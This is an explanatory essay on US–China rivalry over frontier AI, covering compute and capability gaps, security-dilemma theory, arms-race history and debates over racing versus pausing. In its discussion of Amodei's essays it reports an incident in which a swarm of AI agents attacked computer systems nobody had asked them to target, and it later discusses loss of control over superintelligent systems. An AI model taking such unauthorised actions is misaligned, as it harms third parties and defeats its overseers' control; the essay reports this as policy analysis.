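# US–China competition over frontier AI: pressure for speed, risk of escalation and the effect on safety

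## What the two countries compete over, and how this differs from economic competition

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Their companies compete for customers, engineers and capital, as companies do in any large industry. Their governments also compete, partly because each treats the other's progress in AI as a possible threat to its security. Since 2022 the American government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and China has worked to replace them with its own. Commentators commonly call this a race, meaning a competition in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will win. Scholars disagree about whether the two countries are in such a race, and even about what would count as winning it.

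The rivalry centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws in a computer network, so it interests defence ministries as much as commerce ministries. Training and running these models takes processing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips.

Much of the anxiety is about AI systems that may come next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Their paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explains why superintelligence might follow AGI quickly. AI that is good at AI research could help build a better successor,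 which would be better still at the same work, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Some doubt that it would go very far, since new ideas must still pass through procurement, production and ordinary use.

The word "superintelligence" has acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. An American official who speaks of winning at super intelligence may therefore mean chatbots and data centres, while researchers still mostly use the word in its older, narrower sense.

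### Where each country stands in late 2026

American companies lead in models, by a margin that depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available proprietary model had first matched a given model's test score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, scored 337 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December its successor, Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. China is ahead in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the model. Kimi is one of these, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed proprietary models by 177 days.

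The 93-day figure depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one each day until a better open-weight model appears, so it looks worse for China just before a release than just after. Raschka also compares only public models, and notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the true gap is wider.

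Averages over longer periods put the gap higher. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months. The gap also varies by task. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers, deliberately or not, train towards questions they can see.

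Some accounts give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it look very small. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These figures do not contradict the others, because a percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi and Fable 5.2 are about 8% apart. Measuring the gap in months avoids that problem, but the result depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, the same difference in ability would take half as many months to cross. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays constant or even grows.

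The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, project that the American firm Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total compute this year as Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the AI capacity of Colossus 2, an American data centre that is the largest in the world.

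China's position is stronger in data centres and electricity than in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts US data-centre capacity of all kinds at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at more than 24. The US lead is therefore a little over two to one, compared with about seven to one in AI compute. Buildings and power are evidently not what holds China back, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity supply as China's greatest strength. Each country also depends on supplies it does not control. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment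 and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China.

Spending is even more lopsided. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, though these figures exclude whatever the Chinese state contributes. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

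China has a seventh of the United States' compute, yet its models are only a few months behind, and part of the reason may be that it draws on American technology. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part that derives from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all the compute China had. If tilmanr and Schaeffer are right, the lag in months is a poor guide to what China could do alone, or to how fast it would catch up if American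 companies slowed down.

### The security dilemma

Germany does not treat South Korean progress in batteries as a danger to its existence, so a government's concern about another country's good AI needs further explanation. The usual explanation in international relations starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950 in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*.

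Herz argues that because no authority stands above states to protect them from one another, each must look after its own safety. A state cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions, so it acquires some power as a precaution. The neighbour sees the power but not the motive and takes precautions of its own, which gives the first state more reason to worry. Both end up poorer and less safe even if each wanted only to be left alone, which is what makes the situation a dilemma. If one government really does seek to dominate the other, arming against it is a response to a real threat, and the theory does not apply. Whether China seeks superintelligence at all, let alone dominance through it, is disputed.

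Robert Jervis developed the idea in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), partly with simple games. An invented example in the same style shows how little hostility a race requires. Each government gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back while the other races, so both prefer mutual restraint. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint will therefore race if each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to race, and reassurance can stop them by raising *p* above one half.

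Reassurance stops working if a government that races alone wins something so valuable that its payoff rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p* and holding back is worth 1 + 3*p*, so each side does better by racing, however likely the other is to hold back. Both race even if they trust each other completely, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. The belief that AI offers such a prize therefore changes the kind of problem the two governments face, and much of the disagreement about policy is over whether that belief is true.

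Jervis also argued that two variables explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether attack is easier than defence, by which he meant whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. He also asked whether a state with given forces does better to strike first or to wait. The second variable is whether defensive and offensive capabilities can be told apart. A fortress cannot be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that builds fortresses reveals something about its intentions. Jervis thought the situation doubly dangerous when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of capability look alike. When defence has the advantage and they look different, states can protect themselves without alarming others. The other two combinations fall in between.

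It is fairly clear that offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. The same cluster of chips can train a model for drug discovery or for cyberattack, and may well train one model that does both. ExploitBench, a test that appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Defenders want that same skill to learn which flaws to repair first. Some work is a partial exception, such as research on keeping models controllable, which poses little threat to anyone. But a government that built only defensive AI would have trouble showing that it had.

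The first variable, whether AI favours attack or defence, is unsettled. Rendall and colleagues list reasons to fear that it favours attack: it might help to invent new biological weapons, locate an enemy's missile submarines, or make a missile defence good enough to cancel the enemy's deterrent. They also report the contrary view of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others think that spies would pass any advantage to the rival country before its owner could use it. Nobody has the evidence to decide this, since the systems in question do not exist. In Jervis's scheme, AI belongs in the worst case if attack is easier, but if defence is easier, both governments could be reasonably secure even though neither can read the other's purposes.

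### How a security rivalry differs from trade

The plainest difference is in how a country measures its gains. In trade theory, a country benefits if its total gains exceed its losses. If China makes cheaper solar panels, American panel makers lose and American households gain, and the United States as a whole can come out ahead even if China gains more. In a security rivalry, a government cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival, because the rival might turn a larger share into power. A deal that makes both countries richer can then look like a loss to the one that grows more slowly.

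Markets also rarely have a single winner. Several American laboratories sell models of nearly equal quality, and the one in third place still has customers. Some writers hold that competition between states over AI is different, because the first to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think that at most one country could win such a contest, and argue that this is a reason not to enter it. Governments' behaviour depends less on whether the prize is real than on whether they believe in it, as the change from 3 to 5 in the game above shows.

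Another difference is who can enforce the rules. A company that steals a competitor's designs can be taken to court, and one that corners a market may face action from a regulator. The closest equivalent for governments is the World Trade Organization, but its treaties exempt measures that a member judges necessary for its essential security. When China filed a complaint there against American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to address national security issues. No third party could then compel either country to act, and none could enforce any promise they might make about AI.

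Firms can roughly estimate their competitors' size from sales, and Cold War governments could photograph missile silos and count them. But AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what models can do are imprecise. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Outsiders can only guess at the gap between a laboratory's best public model and its best private one. Such ignorance costs firms money, but in a security rivalry it gives each side a reason to plan for the worst. It can also lead both to believe that they would win a confrontation, which Rendall and colleagues list among the ways that wars begin.

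AI is mostly a civilian technology with military uses, which blurs the distinction between civilian and military goods that trade policy depends on. Private companies build frontier models, sell them to banks and students, and in some cases supply the same product to armed forces. A government therefore has to interfere with ordinary commerce to keep a military capability from its rival. If it subsidises its AI industry for the sake of growth, it will look to other countries as though it is arming.

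Last, the methods differ. A company normally gets ahead by improving what it sells. Making a competitor's product worse brings it no direct gain and is often illegal. In a security rivalry, a state gains as much by holding the other side back as by advancing itself, and holding the other side back sometimes takes fewer resources. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes the American chip limits in these terms, as one example of states' general interest in keeping a lead in the most powerful hardware. China's hold on rare earths gives it a similar tool. Some strategists have proposed going further and making cyberattacks on data centres and other kinds of sabotage a deliberate policy.

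These are differences of degree. Governments sometimes use trade policy to gain relative to other countries, and a tariff is one way to hurt a foreign producer. Much of the competition between American and Chinese AI companies is purely commercial. Economic competition and rivalry between the two states occur in the same industry, often in the same transaction.

### A chip sale that profits both sides

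Suppose an American company can sell AI chips to a Chinese cloud provider. The American side would make a profit of $1 billion, and the Chinese side would gain $3 billion because the chips would let it offer services it otherwise could not. According to trade theory, the sale should go ahead, since both sides gain and nobody else loses.

Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), gave a formula for a government that also cares about the gap between its own gain and its partner's. Its utility is *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it worries about a gap in the partner's favour. With the numbers above, *U* is 1 − 2*k*. If *k* is zero, the government values the sale at $1 billion. If *k* is above one half, *U* is negative and the government forbids the sale, even though its own company loses $1 billion.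 If Canada were the buyer, *k* would be close to zero and the government would allow the sale of the same chips.

Washington, however, seems to worry about its lead in AI compute more than about money. If the world's AI compute is 100 units, Epoch AI's estimate puts 72 in the United States and 10 in China. Selling China five units that would otherwise have gone to American data centres leaves 67 and 15, which cuts the American lead from about seven to one to about four and a half to one. If the manufacturer could make five more units for China, so that no American customer went without, the result would be 72 and 15, or just under five to one. Almost all of the change comes from China's gain rather than America's loss, so neither a higher price nor a promise to serve American buyers first addresses the concern.

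The Chinese government might also turn down American chips that its companies badly want, for fear that the United States could cut off the supply once China depended on them. So either government can stop a sale that would be profitable for both sides.

The sale could still go ahead for two reasons. First, the value of *k* is a judgement, which governments may revise. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as standing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, and considers a middle course likelier than either. Second, refusing the sale only makes sense if it keeps the compute away from the Chinese provider. If the provider can get equivalent chips from Huawei or a smuggler, the seller loses its billion dollars and the ratio changes anyway.

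### Is it an arms race?

Popular writing often describes US–China competition over AI as an arms race and compares it to the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses throughout the economy. A warhead is useful to a country only as a threat to others, whereas many countries can use the same language model for ordinary work such as accounting. Calling AI development an arms race assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, when most of the gains could go to both.

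If AI resembles electricity, national power may depend on how widely a country uses it, not on who had the best model in a given month. Jeffrey Ding makes this argument from earlier industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). On this view, a 93-day lead is nearly irrelevant, and a government that sacrifices much to extend it has misunderstood what the competition is about.

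There are good arguments for comparing the competition to an arms race, even if the term does not fit all of it. Hatz notes that the same scholars accept that a broader technology race could contain an arms race in military applications of AI. Some prefer "technology race" as the general term. Stafford and colleagues (2022) model such a race by combining the security dilemma of nuclear competition with features of a patent race, in which nobody knows how far off the goal is and the first to reach it takes most of the benefit. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it supplies concepts precise enough to describe the differences.

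Because AI is so general, the two countries could gain more together, which gives them a reason to accept some inequality in how the gains are divided. But its generality also makes defensive and offensive capabilities hard to tell apart, whereas the Soviet Union could distinguish an American missile from an American power station. The critics therefore seem right about the label "arms race", which is best kept for the military part of the competition. The security dilemma still applies, because it requires only that a rival could turn the technology into power, even if the technology is not a weapon.

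### What past arms races did

People who warn against an AI race often assume that arms races lead to war. This fits one old theory, in which each round of arming feeds suspicion until a crisis sets off a war. But according to another, arming deters attack, so a state that falls behind invites one. Political scientists have tried to settle the question with data for almost fifty years.

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) covers 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics soon objected that Wallace had counted many pairs of countries in the two world wars as separate cases, and a few very large events did supply most of his evidence. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) merged such pairs and measured military build-ups differently.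 In that analysis, a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and ten of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

Later work partly supported Wallace. Susan Sample, in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), compared the competing measures and concluded that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely, although nuclear weapons appeared to restrain it. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) removed one source of bias by identifying arms races among long-standing rivals without first selecting for disputes. They also found that an arms race raised the chance of conflict.

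A correlation like this does not establish that arms races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect conflict, and if they are often right, arms races will precede wars without causing them. Charles Glaser argued in *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000) that when arming is a sensible response to a real danger, the danger explains the war, and the state might have fared worse had it not armed. On his account, an arms race itself does harm when a state arms more than its situation warrants and frightens a rival it could have reassured.

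The statistical studies mostly measured military budgets, and most of the wars they covered came before 1945. Their percentages cannot be used as the probability of war between two nuclear powers whose companies are building data centres. Glaser's question is easier to apply to AI. It is whether a measure, such as a chip ban or a crash programme, responds to a real danger, and whether the other side could tell it apart from preparation for an attack.

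## The case for keeping an American lead

Supporters of an American lead think that advanced AI may give whoever has the best systems power over everyone else. They believe that China's government must not get that power and that it will keep pursuing it even if the United States stops. They conclude that the United States has to stay ahead. Some want to go as fast as possible, while others want a lead so that the United States can slow down without falling behind.

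### The premises

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such progress with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

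A century of progress in a decade means ten years of progress each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in superintelligence would be worth about 20 years of ordinary military progress, close to the Gulf War gap. A seven-month lead, the average Epoch AI finds today, would be worth about six years. If AI only doubled the pace of military research, a two-year lead would be worth four years. The value of a lead therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up military research, and the Gulf War provides no evidence of that speed-up's size.

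Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner needs the stronger claim that superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal before anyone launched it. He imagines better submarine detection, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more cautious. It argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) gives the example of drones, which require somebody to source the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of this work, but then the military advantage would come only once the robots were available.

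In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) trace the same reasoning through several writers and call it the dominance doctrine. They point out that it also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. The case against racing starts here, because anyone who doubts this assumption has little reason to want either country to build superintelligence first.

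Aschenbrenner's argument against letting China reach advanced AI first is mostly about domestic politics. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who sometimes refused to obey. A ruler with robotic forces, AI surveillance of every citizen and reliable lie detection would have no coup or uprising to fear, and could stay in power indefinitely. Aschenbrenner admits to not knowing the Chinese leadership's intentions, but thinks its record at home makes trusting it too risky. He defends democracy more as a way of finding and correcting errors than as a set of correct values.

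This is a serious argument, but the mechanism would work for an elected government too. Robotic police would make it easier for any leader to ignore a court. The case for American control therefore depends on American checks on power surviving a technology that, on Aschenbrenner's own account, removes the need for willing subordinates. People outside the United States may be less ready to assume that those checks will survive. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone.

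Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also makes a safety argument for the lead. In a passage from September 2026 that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks (risks that an AI system won't pursue the goals its developers intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also gives reason to doubt that American companies are preventing these risks. It describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and says that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

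The remaining premise is that China will not stop. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese government had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, but that Americans should plan as though it would. Some direct evidence came in September 2026, when American company heads called for slower development and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Singer thinks, however, that Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. A government may also refuse to slow down because it expects the other side to carry on, which makes a refusal weaker evidence than it seems. Liu gave the same reason when writing about companies, saying that other firms' models would improve whatever he did, so he had "no choice but to join".

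### Winning quickly or buying time

American officials mostly talk about winning. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the comparison suggests a large state programme with a single goal.

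The Trump administration preferred to rely on private companies. Its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, aims to remove regulations, speed up construction of data centres and power supplies, and export American AI to allies. The plan's reason for denying advanced compute to adversaries, quoted in FAI's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, is that compute enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities". The plan also supports research on making AI more reliable and easier to understand, but it does not propose slowing development if that research falls behind.

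Officials used stronger language in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August of the need for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall and colleagues). In testimony to a House committee, Dmitri Alperovitch compared selling China advanced AI chips to selling Moscow rocket technology in 1962. Leavy (2026) responded to Amodei's proposal to slow down with an article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

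Almost all of these people want speed because they want to win, and they see no benefit in delay. A second group thinks delay could be very valuable, and wants a lead so that the US can slow down without falling behind.

Amodei has moved towards this second group. In January 2025 he called in the Wall Street Journal for strong export controls and a "historic advantage" for the United States and the free world (Amodei, 2025). Another of his essays from that period, which Amadori and colleagues quote, suggested that a temporary lead could become durable. By September 2026 he wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still supports export controls and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Bauschard, Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by as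 much as they lead.

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or moving a large share of its compute to alignment research. A two-year lead would let it do so and remain well ahead, but with only two months it would have no margin and would "almost certainly race" through the most dangerous period.

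### What a 12-month lead buys

An American developer with a 12-month lead could stop improving its models for three months to test them and still be nine months ahead, if its Chinese rival progressed at the expected speed. A 12-month lead here means that the rival would need 12 months at that speed to reach the developer's current level.

If the rival works at *r* times the expected speed, it needs 12/*r* months to catch up, so 12/*r* − 3 months remain when testing ends. The table also shows a seven-month lead, close to the current average.

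| Rival's speed | Left of a 12-month lead | Left of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 9 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 times | 5 months | 1.7 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| 3 times | 1 month | rival overtakes during testing |
| 4 times | none | rival overtakes during testing |

With a one-year lead, the developer can misjudge its rival's speed by a factor of almost four and still be ahead when it finishes testing. With a seven-month lead, that factor falls to a little over two. Outsiders' estimates of Chinese data-centre capacity differ by much more than that, although capacity only partly determines speed. A cautious developer would have to plan for the lower rows of the table and might decide it could spare only a few weeks.

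It is also unclear how much the extra time would improve safety. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is probably shorter than that, so by Amodei's own figures the United States cannot get the time it needs just by giving up its lead. It would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and Amodei proposes coordination with China as a third step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that bringing the risk very low would take many years and probably require an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland's fallback is to develop AI as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down too.

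How much of its lead the US would lose through a delay also depends on which work stops. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated AI progress and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse. The US might therefore be able to adopt such a rule without losing all of a seven-month lead, but the rule would not provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

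American companies may find it easier to give up some of their lead in compute than some of their lead in time. If they moved a third of their compute to safety research and China moved none, their lead in compute for everything else would fall from about seven to one to nearly five to one. That is a much more comfortable margin than their lead in time, which is measured in months. Some safety work still needs time, because researchers have to see how a model behaves before they build the next one on it.

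### Whether anyone would spend it

These calculations treat the United States as a single developer, but its lead is held by several competing companies. If one of them pauses, other American laboratories overtake it well before any Chinese one does. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it needs to use it. The national lead may be several times longer, but no company can use it by pausing alone.

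Leicht and Singer describe what companies would need to do to use the American lead to slow down together. They would have to agree on what counts as a slower pace, let someone verify that they were keeping to it, and get the government's consent. President Trump has indicated that he is not interested, and some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. A government that wanted a slower pace could remove the antitrust obstacle and bind companies that refused to join. For now, the officials who speak most about the lead show no wish to use it to slow down.

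In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that planning to build a lead and use it for safety work later is the same in practice as planning to race. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended what he called plan C. Under that plan, the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful competitors catch up. Until the last stage, they behave exactly as they would if they only wanted to win. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause by everyone, governments included, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies, which he accepted might fail. Alexander therefore treats the lead as a fallback, but Buterin's objection still applies to whatever companies do while they wait for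 an agreement.

A company would also have to recognise when to stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on guessing what others will do. Irving prefers a plan in which one company stops first and resumes training if the others do not follow.

Aschenbrenner's first premise, that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, makes the decision even harder, because a leader who believes it will be very reluctant to give up three months. If a few months are not decisive, the leader can give them up, but falling a few months behind China would not be a catastrophe either. The argument avoids this problem only when the lead is long, which explains why Aschenbrenner wants two years and why the argument works poorly for a lead of seven months or less.

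In one real case, a leading company accepted a delay. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would start training its next model at least six weeks late and wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve their successors. Six weeks is longer than Anthropic's whole lead over its American competitors, if the estimate of less than a month is right. But Anthropic accepted the delay before any of the crises for which people want to save a lead, and other laboratories made no matching commitment that would slow the country as a whole.

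In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* against later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, for instance, not commercial deals and looser export controls. This is another reason for caution about the political half of the plan, because the prediction that Washington will build a lead and then give up part of it for safety is the less reliable kind of forecast.

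### Theft, copying and attack

A lead also shrinks if the rival can copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal what it needed. Some of the most valuable secrets are ideas that a person could pass on in an hour's call. Theft of a finished model would be worse. If China stole one on the first day of the three-month test, the 12-month lead would vanish. If China then skipped the testing, it could use the model for three months before the developer resumed work.

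Aschenbrenner proposes locking down the laboratories before the critical period. Others want tighter control of hardware. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the biggest controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now backs three bills on the subject. Whether such controls preserve the lead is disputed.

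If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, they will have less to learn from when American progress slows, which strengthens the case for slowing down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for domestic regulation. Suppose that an American developer with a twelve-month lead pauses for three months of testing, and its rival's speed falls by a quarter during that time. The rival then makes only two and a quarter months of progress, so the developer keeps a lead of nine and three-quarter months instead of nine. If the rival depended entirely on copying, the pause would not shrink the lead at all. Nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying, but the more people worry about copying, the less they should expect a pause to shrink the lead.

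China might also act before the American lead is complete. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought AGI was near. Aschenbrenner shares the worry and expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike. He proposes offering China a deal once an American victory is certain. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology.

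That offer is hard to time. Chinese leaders may still hope to win before an American victory is certain, and once it is certain they have only America's word that it will keep the bargain. They might find an attack more attractive in between, when they can see defeat coming and can still prevent it. An earlier offer would avoid some of that danger, but the United States would have to make it while it still feared losing.

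## The case against racing

Even supporters of an American lead admit that China might attack if it expected to lose. Critics of racing argue that the belief that makes the race attractive also creates this danger. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate every rival, rivals have a strong reason to stop the project by force. A mistake in controlling such a powerful system could also be disastrous, and the few people in charge could dominate their own country too.

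### Dangers that come with the prize

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) takes two assumptions from people who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper does not defend either assumption, but examines what would follow if both were true.

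Like Aschenbrenner, they think an advantage is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence. It also has to arrive suddenly, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or interfere before the leader was far enough ahead.

If the United States started such a project, Chinese leaders who shared the two assumptions would expect it to leave them defenceless, so they would have to act before it succeeded. They might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

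Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of a Chinese attack. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, buildings and researchers it would need. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the project gives the United States no lead, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

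This reasoning identifies a motive for attack but doesn't show how likely an attack is. Still, as in any security dilemma, good American intentions would not remove the motive, because nothing would bind the next president to them.

The same assumptions make losing control of the system both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could defeat those of the country that built it. If the advantage arrives suddenly, researchers will have very little time to find out whether the methods that controlled the last system also work on the next one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall. They argue only that it is more likely in the world that racers describe than in one where progress is slow.

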